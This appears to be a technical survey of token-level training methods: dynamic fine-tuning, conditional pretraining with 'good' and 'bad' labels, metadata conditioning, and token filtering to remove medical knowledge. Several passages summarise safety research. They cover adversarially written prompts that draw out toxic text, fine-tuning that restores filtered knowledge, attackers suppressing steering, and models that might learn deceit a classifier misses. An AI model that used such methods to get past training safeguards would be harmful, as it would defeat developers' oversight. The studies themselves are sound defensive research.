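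The term 1[y = y*] equals 1 when the model's answer matches the example exactly and 0 otherwise. The formula has the form of a policy gradient whose reward for an exact match is 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives the example. If that probability is 1%, the implied reward is 100. Wu and colleagues argued that such large rewards for unlikely answers make training unstable and lead the model to overfit.

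The formula is correct, but it doesn't show that unlikely tokens deserve less weight, which is a question for experiments. A reward of 100 that arrives once in a hundred samples averages 1 per sample, and fine-tuning computes this average directly without drawing any samples. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that the ordinary gradient on the logits is bounded. Its size for the correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token, so it never exceeds 1.

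Wu and colleagues' remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by its current probability:

L = −Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ

The marker sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the weight as a fixed number when computing the update. The push on the correct token becomes p(1 − p).

| Training rule | Push on the token's logit | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
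| Reward weighting, bad text (weight 0.135) | 0.135(1 − p) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| Unlikelihood | −p | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Dynamic fine-tuning gives little weight to words that the model rates as improbable, whereas ordinary training concentrates on them. The weight depends only on the word's probability under the model, so it doesn't measure whether the word is good.

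Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and tested them on five sets of problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. The corresponding figures for the 7-billion-parameter version were 21.3%, 23.6% and 37.2%. Another experiment combined sequence-level and token-level signals. A program removed the wrong answers from the smaller model's own output, and the model then trained on the rest with dynamic fine-tuning, which weighted each token. It reached 35.4%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary training on the same kind of data and 32.0% for GRPO.

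Weighting each answer by the probability of the whole answer left the model at 15.8%, no better than before training. This is a weak test of whether weights need to vary by token, because the product of hundreds of token probabilities is so close to zero that the model learns almost nothing. A fairer variant used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives every token in an answer the same, reasonably sized weight. It reached only 17.2%, so the gain from token-level weighting seems to depend on treating tokens within an answer differently.

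### When the model's confidence is a poor guide

The same paper reports that dynamic fine-tuning failed on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had asked online. It lowered accuracy from 31.2% to 30.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%. Dynamic fine-tuning gives little weight to facts the model doesn't know, because the model assigns them a low probability.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied this limit more systematically in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They replaced the loss −log p with −p, which has the same gradient as dynamic fine-tuning. They also measured how much probability models gave to the training answers before training on them.

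| Task and model | Typical token probability before training | Score with −log p | Score with −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles with letters drawn in keyboard characters, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

The method helps when the model already knows the subject but fails completely when the material is unfamiliar. The amount of training data may matter too. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes token reweighting as an implicit way of selecting easier data. In its experiments, dropping the 10% of examples with the longest solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large. These experiments removed whole examples, so they are only indirect evidence about token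 weighting.

A second problem is that the weights change as the model learns. Minimising −p means maximising the average probability of the training tokens. Suppose the data continue a prefix with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the model gives the first word probability p, the average is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Ordinary training would settle at 0.6. Hu and colleagues proved that dynamic fine-tuning, if it fits the weighted data perfectly at every step, ends with all the probability on the most common word. The method would therefore tend to eliminate a bad continuation that follows a prefix 10% of the time, without any judge. But if 60% of the text after a prefix is rude, and whether it is rude or polite depends on a single next word, the model would tend towards 100% rudeness.

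*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this concentration in practice. During dynamic fine-tuning, the probabilities of tokens the model initially favoured rose towards one, while those of the least favoured fifth fell towards zero. Dynamic fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy from 21.0% to 35.9%. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 64.1% to 53.9%, so it became more consistent but lost some solutions it could previously find. It also benefited less from later reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters gained 19.5 points from reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning but only 3.3 after dynamic fine-tuning, and finished three points lower.

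Wang and colleagues kept the rule but took the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. Average accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose to 39.7%, and the share of problems solved at least once rose to 68.6%. Because the copy is frozen, the target is again the data distribution multiplied by a fixed weight, as in reward-weighted regression, but with the original model's probability in place of exp(R/β). The weight therefore measures how plausible the text is under the original model.

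Hu and colleagues gave that judge more information by showing the frozen copy the correct final answer c. By Bayes' rule, the weight of token yₜ becomes

p₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) · p₀(c | x, y₁…yₜ) / p₀(c | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The fraction exceeds 1 when the token makes the correct answer more likely, so the weight reflects usefulness as well as plausibility. In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 42.7% with this method, 38.7% with frozen weights without the answer, and 35.9% with dynamic fine-tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the basic version scored slightly below the frozen weights, and only a variant that trains on tokens with above-average weights scored higher.

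These experiments tested mathematics, code and factual knowledge, but not a model's values. The formulas suggest that weighting could weaken training on values a model lacks. If a model habitually flatters, and the first word of a candid reply has a probability of 0.01, dynamic fine-tuning pushes the model toward that word a hundredth as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning does. Computing the token weights with a frozen copy of the original model would not help, because that model flatters too. Giving the frozen copy a description of the desired conduct might help, but Hu and colleagues tested only mathematics and code and left subjective outcomes to future work.

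## What does labelling text as good or bad during pretraining achieve?

Weighting changes how strongly a model imitates each piece of text. In conditional training, the model learns to imitate both good and bad text and to tell them apart, so a developer can later ask it for good text.

Korbak and colleagues tested a version that puts the control token "good" before each segment whose automatic score reaches a threshold and "bad" before the rest. To generate text, the developer prompts the trained model with a "good" token. In the Wi-Fi answer, "good" would come before "Restart the router and wait a minute" and "bad" before "Only an idiot would need to ask". The model still learns to predict the insult, but as text that follows "bad".

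Because the control tokens are part of the training text, the model learns to predict them too, so it could write "bad" and then continue with bad text. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of both tokens to zero while the model wrote prose. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model write "good" before each new line, and removed those tokens afterwards. They also left about 1% of segments unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely worsened its behaviour.

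Researchers trained language models on labelled text before they used labels to mark text as good or bad. Keskar and colleagues (2019) trained the language model CTRL on text headed by codes for its origin, such as a web address or a section of Reddit. The decision transformer (Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to reinforcement learning. It trains on recorded sequences of rewards, situations and actions, and when a user specifies a high reward, it produces an action that fits. Conditional training does this with sentences as the actions and only two levels of reward.

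### What the model writes after "good"

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would sample from. In Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis, the target is the distribution of internet text, updated on the evidence that the scorer approved:

p(x | good) = p(x) p(good | x) / p(good)

Suppose 1% of segments are toxic. The scorer mistakenly labels 5% of the toxic segments good, and it correctly labels 95% of the clean ones good. Toxic text labelled good then makes up 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the data, and clean text labelled good makes up 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. After a "good" token, the toxic share is

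0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.9405) ≈ 0.05%

The label divides the odds of toxic text by 19, the ratio of 95% to 5%. A scorer with the same error rates in every context would divide the odds by 19 everywhere, so conditional training has the same weakness as reward weighting. In the hostile forum thread where 90% of replies are insults, a model conditioned on the "good" label would still produce insults 32% of the time.

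The formula also implies that toxic text the scorer misses becomes more common in what the model writes after "good". Suppose the scorer catches every crude insult, and the 5% of toxic segments it misses are all politely worded insults. After "good", the model then writes no crude insults, but polite ones make up 0.053% of its output, compared with 0.05% of the original text.

A model could reach the same distribution by learning only from segments labelled good. Segments labelled bad are still useful in training because a rude sentence also contains grammar and facts, and because a deployed model's prompts will include rude text. Korbak and colleagues argue that conditional training lets a model learn from these segments without reproducing them.

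### Five objectives and three kinds of unwanted text

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression, and compared all five with ordinary pretraining. Their models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The experiment was small even for 2023, but using a small model made it possible to pretrain from scratch under every objective.

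The researchers ran the experiment on three problems. For toxicity, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal data, the detector Scrubadub counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character. For code, a style checker counted violations of the official Python style guide per character. After training, the researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model, rated them with the same scorers, and called the average the misalignment score. They estimated general ability by measuring how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a far larger model, or, for code, from those of Codex, GPT-3's programming variant.

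Conditional training cut average toxicity to about a thirteenth of its level under ordinary pretraining, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also produced the least personal data, and only filtering beat it on code style. It was the only method that no other method beat on both behaviour and ability in any of the three problems. The score was still falling when training ended, as was filtering's.

The table also gives a second measure of ability, which is each prose model's average score after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

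| Objective | Effect on unwanted text | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | – | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | Lowest on toxicity and personal data | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Lowest on code style, strong on the rest | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | Large fall in toxicity, small falls elsewhere | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Small falls | 66.0 | 72.7 |
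| Reward-weighted regression | Small falls | 58.2 | 70.1 |

On personal data and code, filtering moved the model further from GPT-3 or Codex than any other objective did, though it seems to do little harm to the model's abilities here. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering or either weighted objective. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining, and only when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem.

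The training settings partly explain why the weighted objectives did poorly. In the toxicity runs, β was 1 and scores lay between 0 and −1, so a perfect fit under reward-weighted regression would divide the odds of even the most toxic sentences by only 2.7. The researchers chose this β from the settings they tried, so harsher weights may have harmed the model's abilities more. Both weighted toxicity runs also used batches sixteen times larger than those used for the other objectives, so they made far fewer updates on the same amount of text. That could explain much of the drop on GLUE, where a network with no pretraining scored 53.4. In the personal-data runs, the batches were all the same size and the drop almost disappeared.

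### Prompts written to provoke the model

A low average score over unprompted samples is weak evidence of how a model will respond to a user who is trying to get an insult. Korbak and colleagues therefore had InstructGPT write prompts designed to draw out toxic text, personal data or badly styled code. The prompts that worked best in each round were the most likely to be used as examples in the next. They ran ten rounds, and repeated the procedure ten times for each model and problem.

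Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal data, the conditionally trained model's final average score was as little as a tenth of the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method against toxic prompts but the least robust on personal data. None of the models became safe, as scores kept rising through the tenth round under every objective.

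The most effective toxicity prompts against the ordinary model were strings of abuse, which drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96. The most effective ones against the conditionally trained model reached only 0.16. On personal data, however, the conditionally trained model did worse. A plain list of email addresses got it to produce 0.058 items per character, against 0.036 for the worst prompt found for the ordinary model. As with the hostile thread, a "good" token at the start of the prompt can do little to change the output, because after five email addresses in a row, nearly every plausible continuation is another email address.

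### Labels from the start or only at the end

The paper's main finding was that early labels work better than late ones. The late runs started from ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training, and used each of the five objectives for the rest. Conditional training from the start beat all of these runs, usually by a lot.

In this comparison, the paper gives personal-data scores of 0.0013 for conditional training from the start, 0.0018 after fine-tuning on 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 after fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens". The last token count can't be right, because 3.3 billion was the budget for the whole of training. It should be about 330 million, and the paper uses 330 million or 300 million elsewhere for the same run. Korbak repeats the error in the thesis. With the corrected count, the fewer labelled tokens a model saw, the more personal data it produced.

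The model with early labels was also more resistant to adversarial prompts. On personal data, its score after ten rounds of these prompts matched a fine-tuned model's score after one.

However, late labelling was at a disadvantage because the models had to learn two new tokens during fine-tuning. Their behaviour and ability got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter fine-tuning run. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because its results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore favours early labels over late ones, but doesn't directly compare early labels with a well-run RLHF stage.

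### Sentence labels against document labels

Earlier work had put control tokens in front of whole documents. Korbak and colleagues remark in their methods section that conditional training worked "substantially better" when they put the tokens in front of segments instead.

The paper includes no experiment to support this. The only ablation relevant to the labels varies the threshold between good and bad but keeps the unit fixed. The comparison with filtering doesn't settle the question either, because the two methods differ in channel as well as unit. The remark is probably an honest report of preliminary runs, but the paper doesn't state how large the difference was or on which of the three problems it appeared.

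There are good reasons to expect sentence labels to work better than document labels. Take a page of twenty sentences with one insult. Labelling the whole page "good" teaches the model that an insult can follow that label, while labelling it "bad" teaches the model that nineteen harmless sentences are typical of bad text. Sentence labels avoid both errors, but they are also always close to the text they describe, whereas a document label appears once and may be thousands of tokens away by the end of a long document. Having the label nearby might help the model even if the judgements were no finer. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could score whole documents and repeat each document's label before every sentence in it.

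Even a clear result in favour of sentence labels would apply only to features that a scorer can detect in a single sentence. Detoxify learned from human ratings of online comments. Scrubadub works partly by matching patterns such as the format of a phone number, and the style checker checks things like spacing and line length. These are close to pure surface features, so scoring them took little enough compute to be done over billions of tokens. And since the same scorers produced both the labels and the results, a model that had learned to avoid only what Detoxify recognises would have scored just as well. The experiment shows that labels can make a model avoid a measurable feature of text, including under some adversarial pressure, but it didn't test whether a model had learned to be considerate.

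### Control tokens as a basis for alignment

In *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a 2023 forum post, Roger Dearnaley wrote that the paper had considerably lowered his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe in the near term. He proposed labels for deceit, power-seeking, criminality and anger, which a developer could forbid or allow depending on the use. For example, a developer could prevent a customer service model from generating any text labelled "angry" but allow it in a model for writing fiction.

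His main argument is that a model penalised for deceit during reinforcement learning can learn to deceive in ways the classifier misses, whereas people who wrote pretraining text years ago can't adapt to the classifier that labels it. Recognising deceit in their text is still hard, but it is an ordinary machine-learning problem.

Dearnaley also suggested that the software could record the probability of the forbidden "deceit" token before setting it to zero. A sudden rise would be a warning that the model was about to write something deceitful, perhaps because a user had manipulated it. This works only if the model has learned to predict the labels, so a developer who masks the loss on them would lose the warning.

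The most serious objection in the discussion was that the model still contains the bad behaviour, and a single token can trigger it. A software bug could turn it on, as could someone with a leaked copy of the parameters. Dearnaley agreed that it would be unwise to release the parameters of a model trained with a "criminality" label, and suggested first distilling it into a copy with that behaviour permanently off. A developer could also delete the "bad" token before release, though somebody with the parameters might be able to reconstruct it.

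The danger of the switch depends on the threshold. With the error rates used above, 16% of what the model wrote after "bad" would be toxic, compared with 1% for an ordinary model. But the toxicity experiments used a strict threshold that counted only about the safest 5% of sentences as good. The other 95% were mostly harmless, so "bad" mostly meant ordinary web text. If 1% of all the text were toxic, at most 1.05% of what a model wrote after such a token would be toxic. A strict threshold therefore makes the good mode cleaner and the bad mode less extreme. Dearnaley wanted a label that picked out real criminality with high precision, which would do the opposite.

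Another commenter objected that a model unable to generate "bad" passages couldn't warn anyone about a danger or explain why something was wrong. Dearnaley answered that the classifier should label acts of deceit, not discussions of it. "Alice lied to you" would be fine if the model believed it. That rule is sensible, but it needs a classifier that understands what a sentence is doing, and a detector of rude words would fail. Dearnaley also conceded that somebody has to list the bad behaviours in advance, that skilled users will find inputs that fool any classifier, and that an AI more capable than people might invent forms of misconduct that no human text contains.

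In his thesis, Korbak calls the methods he presents, including conditional training, far from a satisfactory solution even for the models of the time. He sees an advantage in staying close to human text, because no reward function will capture everything people want, and a model that writes roughly as people do is less likely to do something nobody would think of. He also points out that people who supply preference data agree only about 70% of the time, which leaves it unclear whose judgment the "good" token represents.

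### Labels for source and quality

Developers have since used the method at much larger scale, mostly for other purposes. Google added control tokens to a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, and Korbak and colleagues report that this was enough for good results on toxicity. In most work from 2025 and 2026, researchers label text by source or quality and measure the model's capabilities.

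Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of its text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens scored an average of 56.7 on ten tasks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Scrambled domain names that meant nothing to a reader also worked, so the researchers concluded that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

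The domain can also steer the model. When the prompt began with Wikipedia's address, toxicity fell several-fold compared with ordinary generation, although nobody had scored any text for toxicity. The address also reduced toxicity, but by less, in a model trained without labels, presumably because that model had seen enough web addresses in ordinary text to learn what kind of text follows this one. An address can also steer the model towards worse output. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

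A model that always sees labels during training comes to depend on them. When Gao and colleagues labelled all the training text and then tested without labels, accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. To prevent this, they left the labels out for the last 10% of training. They also masked the loss on the labels, because they found that learning to predict them was slightly harmful. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large open model, was trained to predict labels for content type, language, domain and source for the first 3.8 trillion tokens. After that, the labels stayed in the text but the model was no longer trained to predict them.

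Adding a second kind of label doesn't necessarily help further. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), putting a web address before the text could improve on ordinary pretraining, and so could putting a coarse quality score after it, but using both did no better than using the address alone.

The closest successor to the good and bad tokens is NVIDIA's *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model grade documents for style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, and put one of five labels from "low" to "high" in front of each. They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code. Its average score over eight tests rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on school mathematics rose from 35.8 to 50.2. In further training of a partly trained model, the method reached the same accuracy as ordinary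 training with up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading.

In a control run from that study, the model trained with quality labels did about as well as an ordinary one when the prompt had no label. The labels had taught it to tell good solutions from poor ones, but it wrote the good ones only when the prompt included the label for them. Bayes' rule predicts this, since averaging over all the labels gives back the original distribution. If the labels mark good and bad values instead, the protection lasts only as long as the developer controls the label in the prompt.

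Cui and colleagues also replaced the five labels with short written critiques, which can describe what is good or bad about a document. The average rose from 53.1 to 55.7, which they attribute to the richer feedback. But an ordinary model, trained without labels, also improved from 46.8 to 49.6 when its prompt contained a critique of the right kind. Labels gained 6.3 points over a baseline with the same kind of prompt, and critiques gained 6.1, so the better prompt seems to account for the whole improvement from labels to critiques.

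### A channel that the text cannot change

In all these methods the label is a piece of text among other text, and a long prompt can outweigh it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the problem with a formula. A model without labels has to guess the kind of text, f, from what it has read so far:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) p(f | text)

Whoever writes the prompt controls the guess p(f | text). A few sentences in the style of Reddit can lead the model to predict that the text comes from Reddit. If the developer supplies f, the model no longer has to guess it. The text still affects the other factor, so supplying f reduces a hostile prompt's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

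Castillo and colleagues trained a model of about 3 billion parameters with a separate component that reads only the labels. The part that writes text can use the output of this component but can't change it. There are 844 labels instead of two, each standing for a group of related features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns, many of which people can interpret. For every segment of about 256 tokens, the model receives a list of some features that are present and some that are absent. The researchers also spliced different documents together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, so the model had to rely on its labels.

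The researchers then steered the model towards a chosen concept and let an attacker add text to the prompt to suppress it. Against an attacker that revised its text over several rounds, the model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26%. Pythia, an older model of similar size that the researchers had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions, is a fairer comparison, and it kept 85%. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts in Pythia and 2 of 37 in the new model.

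These results support combining early labels with a protected channel. They don't show how much each contributes, because the main comparisons are with models that had no such labels in pretraining. An attacker who can write directly into the network's internal activity can still weaken this steering about as much as any other kind. The targets were general concepts, so nobody has yet tried to use this method to keep a model honest.

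Labels this detailed take a lot of compute to produce. Castillo and colleagues spent 5 to 10% of their compute on them, and kept the share that low only by repeating 54 billion tokens of text until the model had seen 500 billion. They estimate that labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. Their model also scored slightly lower than Pythia on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, which they attribute to the repetition.

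A judge can also rewrite text during pretraining instead of labelling it. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model rewrites unsafe continuations but leaves the unsafe text before them in place. The model being trained then practises recovering from a hostile context, the situation in which a "good" token helps least.

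## Which tokens should a model learn from at all?

The simplest weight is a mask, which gives a token a weight of 1 if the model should learn to predict it and 0 if not. A mask never directly lowers a word's probability, but it can still make the word rarer. Suppose "Only an" continues with "idiot" in 10% of the training text and with "administrator" in the rest. If a developer masks "idiot", only "administrator" remains to learn from, so a model that fits the data perfectly gives "idiot" a probability of zero. In a hostile thread where every continuation is an insult, masking the insults leaves nothing to learn from at those points, so what the model writes there depends on how it generalises from other text.

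Loss masking keeps the word in the context, so the model can still learn from it indirectly. If a developer masks "stroke" in "After the stroke, he sold the house", the model still uses the word to predict the rest of the sentence, so it can learn a little about what strokes do to people's lives. Removing the word prevents this, but the sentence then makes less sense.

### Filtering medicine out of a model

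Rathi and Radford studied masking tokens as a way to keep dangerous capabilities out of a model. The models they had the budget to train were too small to show such capabilities, so they tried to keep out medical knowledge instead, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

To label every token, they started with a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. They used Claude, another language model, to pick out about 600 of the autoencoder's features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". Labelling the full training text this way would have taken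 too much computation, so they used a labelled sample to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is disease or computers.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect on medical knowledge by estimating how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 of that model's compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters became more effective as the models grew.

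Prediction error is a slightly unfair test because a loss mask acts on it directly, so the largest models were also tested on questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They kept their scores in other sciences and the humanities, although token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly. In free-form answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models were correct at most a tenth as often as the ordinary model; one, for example, said that bullying, peer pressure and social media can all contribute to botulism.

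### Why tokens beat documents here

A filter can fail by missing medical text or by removing other text. Recall is the share of medical tokens that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed tokens that are medical. Suppose a dataset has two pages of 1,000 tokens each, a first-aid guide with 500 medical tokens and a farming article with 50 about food poisoning. Removing only the guide gives a recall of 91% and a precision of 50%. Removing both pages raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 27.5%. A perfect token filter would remove only the 550 medical tokens, so its recall and precision would both be 100%.

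The real training text had the same problem. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, so removing every document that contained any would have discarded most of the corpus. The document classifier actually used flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in them were medical.

The filters behind the figures of 7,000 and 30 each used the threshold at which its own classifier worked best, so they may have deleted different amounts of text. In a fairer comparison, Rathi and Radford varied both thresholds, deleting between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters each time. When the two filters harmed medical prediction equally, token filtering harmed biology prediction less.

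The labels used to train the classifier could be coarser than the mask. When Rathi and Radford trained the token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, it filtered only slightly worse than when they trained it on token labels, presumably because it had learned which words tend to make a document medical. This helps developers, because labeling a document is much easier for people and language models than labeling each of its words.

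Errors in the labels did more harm. The best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and when the researchers flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting more tokens. This removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. A large enough model can relearn most of the harmless material from what remains, but it still loses some ability in every subject.

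### Undoing the filter

Someone with access to a model's parameters can try to restore a removed subject by fine-tuning the model on it. Rathi and Radford simulated this with medical papers and compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representation of a topic. RMU initially impaired medical prediction far more than filtering did, but a few steps of fine-tuning reversed most of the damage. To bring the largest model back to the ordinary model's level, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 13 times as much after token removal. The gap between masking and removal is consistent with the concern that a model may still learn from masked words because they remain in its input.

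*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Rathi and Radford's work among evidence that undoing a filter takes "orders of magnitude" more fine-tuning compute. That overstates their own comparison, since 13 times is about one order of magnitude and the advantage was much smaller for the weaker filters.

Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start. The same result is useful to developers, who could filter a model for the public and later train the missing subject back into a copy for trusted users. This would take much less compute than training a new model from scratch.

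### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model that knows no medicine can still learn to refuse medical questions, since it might not recognise them. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. But the loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the ordinary model, and the document-filtered model refused everyday questions almost as often as health questions.

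Earlier studies of toxic text had found the opposite, that models which saw less of it became worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford suggest that their models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support, they found that token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. This method wouldn't work for toxic text, since most of its words also appear in harmless sentences.

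The shortcut should also fail where dangerous and useful knowledge share a vocabulary. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) studied this case in *Mark, Don't Erase* and argued for keeping the dangerous material. They put a special token before hazardous sentences about biology during further pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. The operator never gives the deployed model the token, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

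With a 14-billion-parameter model, this cut accuracy on hazardous questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals without the hazardous answers cut accuracy on hazardous questions to 1.9%, but it also cut the general knowledge and biology average to 47.9%. The model trained this way refused 97 of 166 harmless questions about viruses, compared with 33 for the model trained with the marked answers.

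Lee and colleagues then varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct, from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at confining their refusals to hazardous questions, with a correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. Lee and colleagues did not test a model pretrained on filtered text, so the result doesn't directly contradict Rathi and Radford. The two studies' tasks also differed in difficulty, since health questions are easy to tell from everyday requests but a harmless virology question can look much like a dangerous one. Marking requires the developer to keep the model on its own servers, whereas filtering still offers some protection after the parameters are public, so the methods suit different developers.

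### Choosing tokens with a reference model

A developer can also select tokens to make a model learn faster. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rho-1* that a partly trained model learns very little from most tokens. They continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss fell markedly on only 26% of them. Another 51% were already easy, 11% stayed hard, and 12% became harder.

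The method needs a reference model, which in this case is trained on a small set of carefully chosen text. Each token's score is its excess loss, which is the current model's loss on that token minus the reference model's. For example, a web page might contain "The derivative of x² is 2x", followed by "Posted by mike92". The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Current model's probability | Reference model's probability | Excess loss |
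|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 |
| "2x" | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.30 − 0.51 = 1.79 |
| "Posted" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.00 − 4.61 = −1.61 |
| "mike92" | 0.001 | 0.001 | 6.91 − 6.91 = 0 |

Ordinary training adjusts the model most for "mike92", which nobody could have predicted. Excess loss ranks "2x" highest, because the reference model shows that a model can learn it. Lin and colleagues kept the 60% of tokens with the highest excess loss for the small model, and the top 70% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and masked the loss on the rest. The small model's average accuracy on nine mathematics tasks was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. The larger model's was 66.2%, compared with 55.8%.

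Some of this gain may come from the reference model's training data rather than from working at the level of tokens. The reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of good mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, which gave it information that ordinary training on the web pages lacked. When Lin and colleagues had no high-quality reference data and used the model's own training text for the reference instead, the average gain was at most 3.3 points. The tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that much of the original gain came from the curated text.

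Later researchers kept the idea of selecting tokens but questioned the method. *ssToken* (2025) credits methods of this type with substantial improvements over training on every token, and calls for more practical ones that depend less on a separate reference model. In *ESLM*'s (2025) comparison, Rho-1 used 12% more compute than the baseline, and selecting tokens at random used nearly four times as much. *ESLM*'s own method, which keeps tokens whose risk score passes an adaptive threshold, used 16% less. A version that applied the same idea to whole sequences used 15% less, so nearly all of the saving came from the selection rule rather than from selecting individual tokens.

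### Choosing the tokens where the model is unsure

In reinforcement learning, a mask can restrict training to the points where the model could easily have written something else. The usual measure is entropy, which depends on all the next-token probabilities p(v) at one position:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. When the choice is between two words, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 0.99. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy on more than a million tokens that a Qwen3 model wrote while solving competition problems. Over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672, which for two words requires a split about as close as 60 to 40. Words with high average entropy included "however", "suppose" and "because", which often start a new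 line of reasoning. Low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

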